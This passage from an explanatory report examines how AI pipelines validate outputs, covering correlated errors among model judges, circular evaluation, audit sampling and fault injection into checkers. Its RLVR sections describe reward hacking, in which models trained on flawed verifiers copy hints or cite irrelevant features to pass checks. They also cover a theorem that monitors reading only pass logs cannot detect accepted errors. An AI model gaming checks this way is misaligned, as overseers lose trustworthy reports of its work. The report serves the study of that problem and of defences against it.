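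| The judge agrees with experts 93.3% of the time | 300 labels from experts who did not see its verdicts |
| Scores match human judgment | One expert's inspection of outputs from 10 to 15 documents |
| Days of work cut to 20–100 minutes | Managers' estimates of the time needed by hand |

The hallucination figure reflects how closely the rules resemble the source text, not how many of them are false. A program compared each rule with the most similar sentence in the source and scored the match on a scale where 1 is the closest. Rules scoring at least 0.65 counted as supported and those below 0.40 as hallucinations, while 12.0% fell in between. A rule that reversed a condition, like the alarm in the pump record, could share nearly all its words with the source and count as supported. Without the checking layers, the hallucination figure was 15.7%, so the layers brought the rules closer to the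 wording of their sources. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same documents they report on.

The 300 expert labels are the best evidence about the judge. If a "positive" verdict means approval, the published precision of 0.941 implies that experts would have rejected about 6% of the rules the judge approved. At that rate, about 160 of the 2,782 automatic approvals would be mistakes. Together with the other published figures, the precision also implies that the experts rejected about 70 of the 300 rules and that the judge approved about 14 of those 70, or one in five. The overall agreement looks better than this because most of the rules were good.

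The labels cover individual rules, not the 812 working documents that the pipeline produced from them. The only outside evidence of those documents' quality is the single expert's inspection, which has no published scores.

### When a model judge is still internal

Even a judge that understands language is an internal validator if the pipeline uses its verdicts to retry, rewrite or select outputs, as SAGE does. A judge outside that loop may still lack independence if it shares a model family, a prompt or a training signal with the generator.

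NHS England's synthetic hospital notes, which developers can use to test medical software, illustrate both situations. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model writes each note from a description of an event, such as a ward round. A model validator then compares the note with the description and the patient's details, and rewrites the note if it finds faults.

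To evaluate the finished notes, the team had a model score each one on whether it contained all the vital information from the event and the patient's details. The validator had already revised the notes to meet almost the same criterion, so a high score would partly measure how well the validator had worked.

Clinicians found different faults. The pipeline left out some types of note that real hospitals produce, and its notes didn't record that staff had ruled out "red-flag" symptoms (signs of serious illness). A validator that compares each note with its event can't detect an event that the pipeline never planned. After this feedback, the developers added the missing event types and a step that selects the symptoms to rule out.

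Human review can also lose its independence. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer before making their own judgment tended to agree with it even when it was wrong. The experts who labeled the 300 rules avoided this influence because they didn't see the judge's verdicts. When reviewers approve a rule without edits, SAGE stores it as calibration data for its judge. Many of those rules reached a reviewer because the judge had given them a low score, so their approval can teach the judge to flag fewer rules but not to catch more errors.

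### What circular evaluation does to a ranking

Dietz and colleagues call it circularity when an evaluator has also influenced the system it evaluates. They illustrate it with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by matching keywords. If an evaluator treated BM25's top ten documents as the correct answers, a search engine that used BM25 would get a perfect score, whatever its users thought of the results.

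Their experiment with reordered search results, which produced the inflated scores described earlier, also measured the effect on rankings. They ranked 60 search systems from a 2024 competition twice, once with labels from human assessors and once with labels from a model judge called Umbrela. The two rankings differed on which system was better in 8% of pairs. This rose to 18% after the researchers used Umbrela to reorder every system's results.

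Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top 20 reordered systems it was 0.44, which means the two rankings ordered about 28% of pairs differently. The judge was least reliable among the best existing systems, which new research usually has to beat.

Part of this fall may instead be because reordering every system by the same grades makes the systems more alike, and evaluators tend to disagree more when comparing similar systems. But that wouldn't explain the inflated scores.

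Since the reordering did improve the results, a developer has good reason to build such a judge into a system, but then needs a different measure to report the system's quality. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one model family for evaluation, although different families may share training data. They prefer a vote by a panel of models that excludes any model related to the system under test.

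### Two judges can miss the same errors

How much a second judge adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of bad outputs, and the pipeline accepts an output only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the bad outputs. If they always miss the same ones, they both miss 10%, and the second judge adds nothing. More generally, if each judge misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

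share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m).

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are bad, and assumes that neither judge rejects a good one.

| Checking | Bad outputs accepted | Accepted-error share |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20 | 2.4% |
| Two judges, ρ = 0 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Two judges, ρ = 0.21 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Two judges, ρ = 0.56 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Two judges, ρ = 1 | 20 | 2.4% |

The values 0.21 and 0.56 come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who asked model judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. The 0.21 is the average for ten judges made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The 0.56 is for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91% to 93% of the time but erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In the table's example, a correlation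 of 0.56 means that when one judge misses a bad output, the other also misses it 60% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues express the same loss as an equivalent number of independent judges, which is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n judges with average correlation ρ. By this measure, the ten small judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the three frontier judges to about 1.4.

The advice to use judges from different model families has mixed support. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, as did more accurate models. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, however, frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. A frontier judge and a small one had a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the accuracy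 of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT, Claude and Grok together reached 93.3% without any small judges.

Some of the errors that frontier judges share may be label errors. When a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is scored as wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made real mistakes 4% of the time, the judges would appear to be about 92% accurate, and the correlation between any two judges' errors would be 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of random label errors and found little change, but they report that test for the ten small judges, which make many more mistakes of their own.

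Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member. These models are now old, and the test deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, but Kohli attributes only a small part of the shortfall to difficult items.

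*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows why voting often can't fix shared errors. At least one of the 15 models tested answered correctly on 98.4% of the legal questions, but the majority vote got only 84.3% right, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that checking for disagreement won't expose shared errors that models make consistently, because their answers then contain no contradiction.

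When every judge must approve an output, adding judges also means rejecting more good outputs. If two judges each independently reject 10% of good outputs, together they reject 19%. A developer who counts each extra approval as independent evidence will overestimate the benefit of adding judges and may overlook the good outputs lost.

### An audit of automated research systems

Systems that automate research can combine all these forms of internal checking. A single pipeline may propose an idea, run the experiments, write the paper and review it. In *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 21 such systems using public papers, code and documentation. For each system, they coded the goal it optimizes, how it validates results, and whether other researchers have a way to challenge and reuse its output.

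For validation, the codes were:

- **Strong collapse:** the system relies on self-review, models from the same family, benchmark scores or other evaluators that the authors place within the producer's own boundary.
- **Weak collapse:** the system adds checks such as review by a different model or verification of citations, but results can proceed without independent validation.
- **Mitigated:** a check from outside the system must succeed before the system treats a result as valid.

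Fifteen systems received the strong code, six the weak code, and none the mitigated one. CycleResearcher, one of the 15, uses a reviewing model's scores as the reward for training the model that writes the papers, so a high score from that reviewer shows mainly that the training worked. AutoResearchClaw received the weak code because it verifies citations, which can establish that a reference is real but not that the paper's claims are true. The AI Scientist also received the weak code because human reviewers at a conference workshop assessed its papers only after the system had finished, so their reviews did not affect its decisions.

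Wang and colleagues contrast these with four systems outside the 21 in which an external check controls the loop. Robin, which searches for new treatments, proposes molecules that count as validated only after laboratory tests confirm their effect. Latent-Y does the same for antibody designs. CRISPR-GPT, which plans gene-editing experiments, requires an expert's approval at critical points. In the fourth, a project to formalize a plasma physics result, Lean checked the proofs while a mathematician supervised.

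Unlike a model judge, a laboratory test can't be swayed by persuasive output and wasn't trained with the generator's help. It can still be a poor guide to the final goal, since a molecule that works in a dish may not help a patient. The Lean example depends on the mathematician as well as the proof checker, since Lean can't check whether a statement says what it was meant to say.

The count of 15 comes from a position paper whose authors both devised the categories and applied them. They selected systems with enough public documentation, and they say the rates don't estimate how common internal validation is in the field. The codes describe how each system makes decisions, so a strong code doesn't mean the system's results are wrong.

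The boundary of "internal" is also debatable. Five of the 15 entries list benchmark feedback as part of their validation, and the coding rules treat such feedback as internal. Yet Wang and colleagues describe ERA, which writes scientific software and keeps what scores well on public leaderboards, as using external validation. If other people wrote a benchmark's tests and answers, its scores are at least partly independent of the system, although a system that optimizes for those scores can still exploit gaps in the tests. A different boundary would give a count below 15.

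### What internal review is good for

Critics of internal validation generally still want developers to use it. Wang and colleagues call internal validators indispensable for rapid iteration and accept that no pipeline can wait for a laboratory or a peer reviewer at every step. They want external checks when a result becomes a claim that others will rely on. They accept that a model could someday serve as an independent validator, provided someone demonstrates its independence.

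Internal checks catch real faults at a scale that people can't match. Porto required files to have some content, which stopped empty ones, and SAGE compared rules to remove duplicates that its judge had let through. SAGE's checks also sent 1,114 of the 3,896 rules to human reviewers. Without those checks, the pipeline would have approved every rule with no review.

The cost can be very low. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that writes templates, each of which can generate many exam questions about data recorded over time, such as heart signals, stock prices and weather. Every template must run without errors, pass review by a model judge, and pass a test in which several models answer its questions. The pipeline discards a template if weaker models do better than stronger ones, since that usually indicates a faulty question. Generating and checking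 one accepted template costs about $0.09, and most accepted templates need only one or two rounds.

The last filter makes clever use of internal evidence, but it limits what the finished exam can show. Gwiazda and colleagues present the fact that GPT-5 outscored GPT-4o as confirmation that the exam distinguishes between models. But the filter had already removed templates on which stronger models did worse, so it accounts for some of the exam's ability to distinguish between them.

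A test outside the pipeline gives better evidence that the questions are useful. The researchers trained a small model on 2,000 generated questions about heart signals and tested it on an existing set of questions about different recordings. Its accuracy rose from 21.8% to 47.0%. Training instead on generated questions about finance and weather raised it to 39.7%, so most of the gain came from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format. The other 7.3 points suggest that the questions also taught the model something about heart signals.

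## What the record of passes cannot reveal, and what an audit adds

Laboratory tests and expert reviews are expensive, but a pipeline can log every request, output and verdict at almost no cost. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no monitor can guarantee finding the accepted errors from this log alone, however long it grows.

Suppose an operator writes only "pump leaking at the seal", the model fills in P-1, and the validator accepts the record. The leaking pump could have been P-1 or P-7. The request, the output and the verdict are the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads only those must raise an alarm in both or in neither. More entries of the same kind don't help, because they are also the same in both cases.

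### How acceptance can rise while correctness falls

Moya and colleagues study a model during RLVR and sort its outputs into three groups. Correct outputs do the intended task and pass, accepted errors pass without doing the task, and rejected outputs fail the validator's check. They assume the validator stays the same throughout training and never rejects a correct output, so the correct share of all outputs is p(1 − q), as in this report's earlier arithmetic.

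The average reward is simply p, the pass rate. In their idealized version of training, which takes exact and infinitely small steps, p can never fall. But q can move either way, and correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

The left side of the inequality is the correctness lost because the passing outputs shift toward errors, and the right side is the correctness gained because more outputs pass. A training run has a stage where reward rises while correctness falls if and only if the inequality holds at some moment in the run.

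For example, suppose the pass rate p is 0.6 and the share of passes that are wrong, q, is 0.3, so that 42% of outputs are correct. If p rises by 2 percentage points and q by 1, the rise in p adds about 1.4 points to the share of correct outputs and the rise in q subtracts about 0.6. The share of correct outputs therefore increases, even though errors make up more of the passes. If q rises by 3 points instead, it subtracts about 1.8 points and the share of correct outputs falls.

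Two effects change q. The first, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, always raises it. Accepted errors influence the training update in proportion to their share of the passes, so the update reinforces them more as they become more common. The second, leakage, arises because the same parameters produce every output. A change that makes correct outputs more likely than rejected ones may also make accepted errors more likely, possibly by a larger amount. Leakage can also hold q down.

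In a simulation with a small model, the change in correctness depended on the initial share of accepted errors among the passes. When that share was 10%, correctness improved throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. The pass rate rose in all three cases.

### Why more logging doesn't help

The proof of the detection limit compares two training runs with the same initial model, prompts, validator and random numbers. Every accepted output is correct in the first run, but some are wrong in the second. The training procedure never checks outputs against the truth, so at the first step both runs draw the same prompt, produce the same output, receive the same verdict and make the same update. They therefore begin the second step with identical models, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

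At the end, the two records are identical, even if they include every probability and gradient. A monitor that makes no random choices gives the same result for both, so it either raises a false alarm in the first run or misses the problem in the second. If the monitor does make random choices, its detection rate in the second run equals its false-alarm rate in the first. The argument also applies to a pipeline that never trains its model, such as a repair loop, as long as no part of it receives information about which accepted outputs are correct.

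A monitor that knows some accepted outputs are errors still can't tell from the record which ones they are. Swapping the labels in the second run, so that accepted errors become correct outputs and vice versa, leaves the record unchanged, and both versions contain errors. The monitor's verdict on any particular accepted output is therefore right in one version and wrong in the other, so in at least one version the monitor is wrong at least half the time.

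The same exchange means that no adjustment to training is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer. If an adjustment makes them rarer in one version, it makes correct outputs rarer in the other. This applies to the common penalty for moving away from the original model, which limits how far the model can drift but not in which direction.

### Knowledge from outside the record

These limits on what a monitor can guarantee apply when any accepted output might be right or wrong. Developers usually know enough to rule out some of those possibilities. For example, if a record may name only a pump from the operator's log, and the log mentions only P-7, then a record that names P-1 must be wrong.

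Some of the remedies for reward hacking use such knowledge. The renaming test for train puzzles assumes that a real rule still works when the objects have new names, and CALIF assumes that a good response is reasonably probable given the request alone. A model judge also has knowledge from its training. Judges can therefore still be useful despite the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee that their assumptions about the task are true.

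The assumption that validators never reject correct outputs often fails. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Without the assumption, the monitor still fails, because the worlds it can't tell apart remain possible. Any remedy also becomes more complicated, because the model could write fewer wrong answers that the validator accepts while also ceasing to write correct answers that it had been rejecting.

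### Using audits to correct training

An audit adds what the record of passes lacks, a check of accepted outputs against the intended task. Moya and colleagues use audit results to correct the model during training. They audit each accepted output with a known probability. If that probability is one in four, they count each error found four times to account for errors in the outputs they didn't audit. They use these weighted errors to estimate which change to the model would make accepted errors more likely, then adjust the model in the opposite direction.

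That push can also suppress correct outputs, so the paper's main method, projected audit correction, removes the part of the push that would slow the growth of the pass rate. If the pass rate keeps growing while accepted errors decline, correct outputs must increase. The guarantee holds only while the audits represent the accepted errors well enough and the push is stronger than the pressure from the validator's reward.

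The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. They first trained it on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to given rules, but the validator checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so a model could pass by copying it. The table gives results on new prompts, averaged over five runs.

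| Training method | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Validator's reward alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, every pass audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Simple correction, every pass audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Simple correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

After training, every version of the model had a pass rate of about 99%, including one whose outputs were almost always wrong. The other versions' outputs were almost always right. Auditing a quarter of the passes took an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293 and lowered the projected method's correctness by only two points. The projection sped up learning, with 85.0% of outputs correct after five rounds compared with 65.6% without it, but it didn't improve the final result.

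The experiment favors audits in two ways. The researchers had already taught the model the shortcut, so there were many errors to find, and a program supplied the true answer for every audit. Human auditors would be slower and sometimes wrong.

### Auditing a sample of passes

A developer who only wants to know how good a pipeline is can use a much simpler audit. Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 outputs and 980 pass. An expert checks 100 randomly chosen passes and finds 20 wrong. The estimate of q is 20%, so about 980 × 0.8 = 784 outputs are both accepted and correct. About 78% of requests therefore received a correct output, compared with a pass rate of 98%.

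A different sample of 100 would have given a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, has the limits

```
q̂ + z²/2n  ±  z × √( q̂(1 − q̂)/n + z²/4n² )
-------------------------------------------
                 1 + z²/n
```

where q̂ is the share of errors in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the interval for q runs from about 13% to 29%, which means that between 697 and 849 of the accepted outputs are correct. That is a wide range, but even its favorable end is far below 980.

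The 20 rejected outputs may include some correct ones. With so few, the expert can read them all.

If the expert had found no errors in the 100 passes, q could still be as high as 3.7%, or 36 of the 980. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the sample size and gives a similar limit of 3%. To bring the Wilson limit down to 1%, the expert would have to check about 380 passes without finding an error. A small audit can therefore show that a pipeline is bad, but showing that a pipeline is very good takes a much larger one.

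The calculation also requires a random sample, because the error rate can depend heavily on how the claims are chosen. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts who did not see the verifier's verdicts checked 100 medical claims it had accepted. Two of the 89 claims chosen at random were wrong (2.2%), compared with three of the 11 that a model judge had disputed (27.3%).

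Disputed claims made up 11% of the sample but, judging by the published figures, only about 4% of all accepted claims. Pooling the two groups would give an error rate of 5%. Weighting each group by its share of all accepted claims gives 3.2% (interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or roughly 450 wrong claims among 14,274. Reading the disputed claims first is a good way to find errors to fix, but their error rate is a poor guide to the error rate of the rest. None of the five errors was a fabrication. One claim, for instance, gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, an error that a reader without the guideline would be unlikely to notice.

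### When the auditor makes mistakes

Few developers can pay experts to check every sample, so many use a model judge as the auditor. Let e be the share of audited outputs that are really wrong, m the share of wrong outputs that the judge misses, and f the share of good outputs that it rejects. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs when m and f are both 10%.

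| | e = 30% | e = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 270 | 9 |
| Good outputs rejected | 70 | 99 |
| Share of rejections that are real errors | 79% | 8% |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns. The same effect helps explain why most of GPT-5.2's rejections of the newer models' Lean translations were mistaken.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools for predicting violence, states that when 1% of cases are positive, a tool must be at least 99 times as likely to flag a positive case as a negative one for half its flags to be right. By the same calculation, if 1% of outputs contain errors, a judge that misses 10% of those errors would have to reject fewer than 1% of good outputs for half its rejections to be right.

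The education company MagicSchool had this problem with the model judges that monitor its products. According to *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), real failures became so rare that even a 1% false-alarm rate overwhelmed the analysts who reviewed the alerts. The company made its judges more lenient and tested them on severe failures that they should always reject. For critical checks, it used panels that pass an output if any judge approves it. If two independent judges had the error rates in the table, such a panel would reject only 1% of good outputs but miss 19% of bad ones. With e at 1%, 45% of the panel's rejections would be real errors, compared with 8% for a single judge.

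Automatic checks can still help people decide what to read first. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) describes an audit of programs that had produced the right number in a benchmark on electricity grids. In the 572 cases used to assess them, five automatic checks flagged 90% of the programs that human review found invalid, but only 43% of their flags were correct. Two engineers therefore reviewed the flagged programs, and the review also covered every unflagged program. The researchers had drawn the samples by a fixed random procedure before anyone judged them, so nobody could choose convenient cases.

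### Correcting the estimate

If a developer knows m and f, they can correct the overall error rate even without knowing which rejections are mistaken. The judge's observed rejection rate, r, is e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives

e = (r − f) / (1 − m − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Suppose the auditor who rejected 20 of 100 passes wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones. The corrected estimate of q is (0.20 − 0.10)/0.80, or 12.5%, and the estimated number of correct outputs rises from 784 to about 858. This is above the earlier range of 697 to 849 because the Wilson interval accounts for sampling error but not for the auditor's mistakes.

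The correction needs its own data, because m and f come from comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a set of outputs. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and narrowing the interval to 10 points takes about 200 labels. When errors are rare, a small mistake in f can greatly change the estimate of e. If the judge rejects 10.8% of outputs and m is 10%, then e is 1% when f is 10% and 2.2% when f is 9%.

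A judge's error rates can also differ from one model's outputs to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore warns against measuring them once and applying them to every model in a comparison. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

The labels used to grade the judge can be wrong too. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers planted a false claim and labeled each answer only by whether it repeated that claim, although the judges were looking for any factual error. Judges often rejected answers that had avoided the planted claim, which looked like false alarms. Reviewers examined 25 of these rejections and found no clear false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had caught a different error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear.

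### Testing a validator with faulty outputs

An audit can only find mistakes the pipeline has already made. Developers can also add mistakes to an output on purpose and see whether the validator catches them, which software engineers call fault injection or mutation testing. They start with an output known to be correct and confirm that the validator accepts it. Then they introduce one fault at a time and count how many faulty versions still pass.

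For the pump log, a developer would write a correct record and then introduce the earlier errors one at a time, starting with P-1 in place of P-7. The developer would learn in minutes that all five earlier checks accept the faulty records, without waiting for a night shift to restart a broken pump.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) used this approach, also called fuzzing, to test reward checkers for mathematics, code and JSON tool calls (function calls). Ray wrote checkers with deliberate but realistic bugs and generated wrong answers to test them. On average, the buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray then added checks to the tool-call checker one at a time.

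| Check added | Wrong tool calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| The tool is the right one | 374 |
| The inputs have the right values | 187 |
| There are no extra fields | 124 |
| No field appears twice | 62 |
| The message is one JSON object and nothing else | 0 |

The largest improvement came from comparing the inputs with the correct values, which a schema doesn't contain. Ray also tested how easily a search could exploit the original bugs. Given a fixed set of possible answers and only the checker's verdicts, 98 of 100 searches found, within two tries, a wrong tool call that passed.

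A perfect score on such a test can be misleading. When Ray gave 80 of the faulty tool calls to jsonschema, a widely used schema checker, the checker accepted none. But it had failed to parse any of them, so the result doesn't show how it treats a well-formed call with the wrong contents.

*GateTruth* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests for chip designs. If a set of test files was missing, every faulty design failed with the same setup error, and the software counted 100% of the faults as caught. Running the correct design first would have revealed this, because that design would have failed too. After repairs, the tests caught 1,105 of 1,149 faulty designs.

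Tests like these can also reveal problems before training begins. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had models explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Each policy used only ten features, so a program could determine exactly which ones decided the outcome. The researchers wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two.

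One checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It chose the worse explanation 21% of the time, because citing irrelevant features never lowered an explanation's score. When a model was trained on that checker, the checker's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one explanation from late in training, the model cited eight features when only three had determined the decision. The true score was lower than with an exact checker in all ten repeat comparisons, but the size of the difference varied too much to predict.

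### Faults that the author did not foresee

Ray's final tool-call checker accepted none of the 500 wrong calls, but Ray had chosen both the faults and the checks that catch them. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, argue that such a test is circular because a validator's author invents faults from the failures they already had in mind, which are the same ones they wrote the validator to catch. A good result shows that the author was consistent, but it doesn't measure how the validator handles failures they never thought of.

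Bhardwaj and colleagues had a catalogue of 69 tasks for AI agents, each with its own validator. To make the faults more independent, they wrote programs that damage a correct output without reading or running the validator's code, and an automatic test enforces this restriction. They also showed five AI agents each task's purpose, but not its validator, and asked them to write faulty outputs.

Together with earlier manual checks, this work found 47 defects in validators that had already passed review. One bookkeeping validator required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category, so an agent could pass it by deleting all the transactions. Another was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to law report series on its own list, so it never examined a citation to an invented series.

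After repairs, the validators accepted none of the 171 faulty outputs made by the programs, which puts the upper limit on the rate of wrongly accepted outputs at 2.2%. But the repairs were based on those same kinds of fault, so Bhardwaj and colleagues left the validators unchanged and tested them on a new kind. The earlier programs had emptied the whole file or filled it with meaningless text. The new ones kept the file's structure but removed its content, leaving headings with nothing under them or functions that did nothing.

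The validators accepted 21 of the 67 new faulty outputs, but on review, seven of the 21 were not faulty. One task, for example, required that software tests contain no fixed waiting times, and an output that deleted the contents of the tests met that requirement. Excluding those seven leaves 14 accepted out of 60, or 23.3%, with an interval from 14.4% to 35.4%. Three of the 14 passed because the developers had made one validator require text under each heading but hadn't changed three similar validators. As a result, a data-processing agreement with headings and no clauses still passed.

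Damaged outputs can't expose every weakness. Two AI agents that hadn't written the code later found defects in the software around the validators. One defect was in an installer's test, which used a stand-in for the operating system that always reported success, although many real systems refuse that kind of installation. No faulty output would have revealed this, because the error was in how the test simulated the operating system.

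The injected faults are also not fully independent, because the same people wrote the tasks, the validators and the programs that damaged the outputs, and no automatic test can remove the influence of what they remember. The 23.3% figure is not an estimate of q either, because q also depends on how many of the pipeline's own outputs are faulty. The developer can learn that only by auditing outputs the pipeline produced.

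## Outside measures, and when a pass is strong evidence

An audit needs something to compare outputs with, and some options are further from the pipeline than others. Reference answers are the closest, because someone writes them once and a program applies them. Experts who judge each output without knowing its source are further away, followed by the people responsible for using the output, and then by its effects on the people it was meant to help.

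| Outside measure | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | Writing and checking them for every task | Correct outputs that differ from the reference, and requirements nobody wrote into it |
| Blinded expert review | An expert's time for every output | Faults that appear only in use |
| Acceptance by the people responsible | Time from the few people who know the system | Faults of a kind they have let through before |
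| Effects on users | A long trial with a comparison group | Which part of the output caused the effect |

Software projects readily supply reference answers. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 problems reported in open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives the report and the code and writes a patch, which the benchmark checks with tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular fix. They can also be too lenient, because a project's reviewers care about much that the tests don't cover.

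### Passing the tests and respecting the design

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures part of what tests leave out by looking at design constraints, a project's rules about how its code should solve a kind of problem. A rule might require certain functions to pass errors on instead of handling them, for example. Developers rarely write these rules down, but they express them when reviewing each other's code. Language models extracted 10,885 candidate constraints from review comments and matched 2,458 to particular issues. Human annotators kept 1,787 of these, covering 495 issues in six projects.

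One issue concerned duplicate results from databases in Django, a framework for building websites. The developers accepted a patch that removed the duplicates with the function distinct(), then withdrew it because it failed with PostgreSQL, a common database. The issue stayed open for almost ten years. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro also chose distinct(), and its patch passed every test in the benchmark.

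Three model judges compared each patch with each relevant constraint and labeled the constraint satisfied, violated or not applicable. A verdict of satisfied or violated needed at least two votes. The table shows four of the seven combinations of agent and model. The first two rows use issues from SWE-bench Verified, and the others use the harder SWE-bench Pro.

| Agent and model | Passed the tests | Violated a constraint | Passing patches that met every applicable constraint |
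|---|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 36.2% | 45% |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | 70.3% | 43.4% | 36% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.7% | 37.2% | 53% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 39.9% | 35% |

Some passing patches outside the last column broke no rule, because no constraint applied to them. In the first row, 42.4% of all patches passed the tests without satisfying the constraints, and 21.0% of all patches had no applicable constraint. So at least 21.4% of all patches, or 28% of the passing ones, passed the tests but broke a rule.

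Whether a patch passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it respected the design. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 53% of the passing patches met every applicable constraint, compared with 48% of the failing ones. Chance could explain the association in all seven settings.

Some of that weakness may come from errors by the judges, which could hide a real association. Two experts reviewed the verdicts on 318 patches and agreed with 80.8% of them. The standard is also demanding. Some constraints come from the review of the change that fixed the issue, so the human author may have learned of them only when a reviewer objected. Yu and colleagues also found that some developer-approved fixes did not fully meet the relevant constraints.

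When the researchers gave the agents the constraints and asked for a revision, Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell only from 37.2% to 30.8%, and every model except GPT-5 passed fewer tests.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the patch

A project's maintainers decide which proposed changes, or pull requests (PRs), to merge into the main code, and they may reject a patch for reasons other than a design constraint. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

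The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. After this adjustment, the tests' scores were still 24 points higher than the maintainers' on average, and roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. The Wilson interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the same model's adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The finding is more robust than that range suggests, though, because a looser standard gave a similar result. When METR counted a patch as good if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were still about half their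 test scores.

Not every rejected patch is an accepted error. Maintainers rejected some because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A user who only wants the bug fixed might be happy with a patch from the second group. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a patch after comments. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so "half" is not an estimate for current models.

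Because asking maintainers to review every new model's patches would be slow, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asks them to write down in advance what they would require. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks, each of which took its authors more than 40 hours. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch receives a weighted total of all the criteria it meets.

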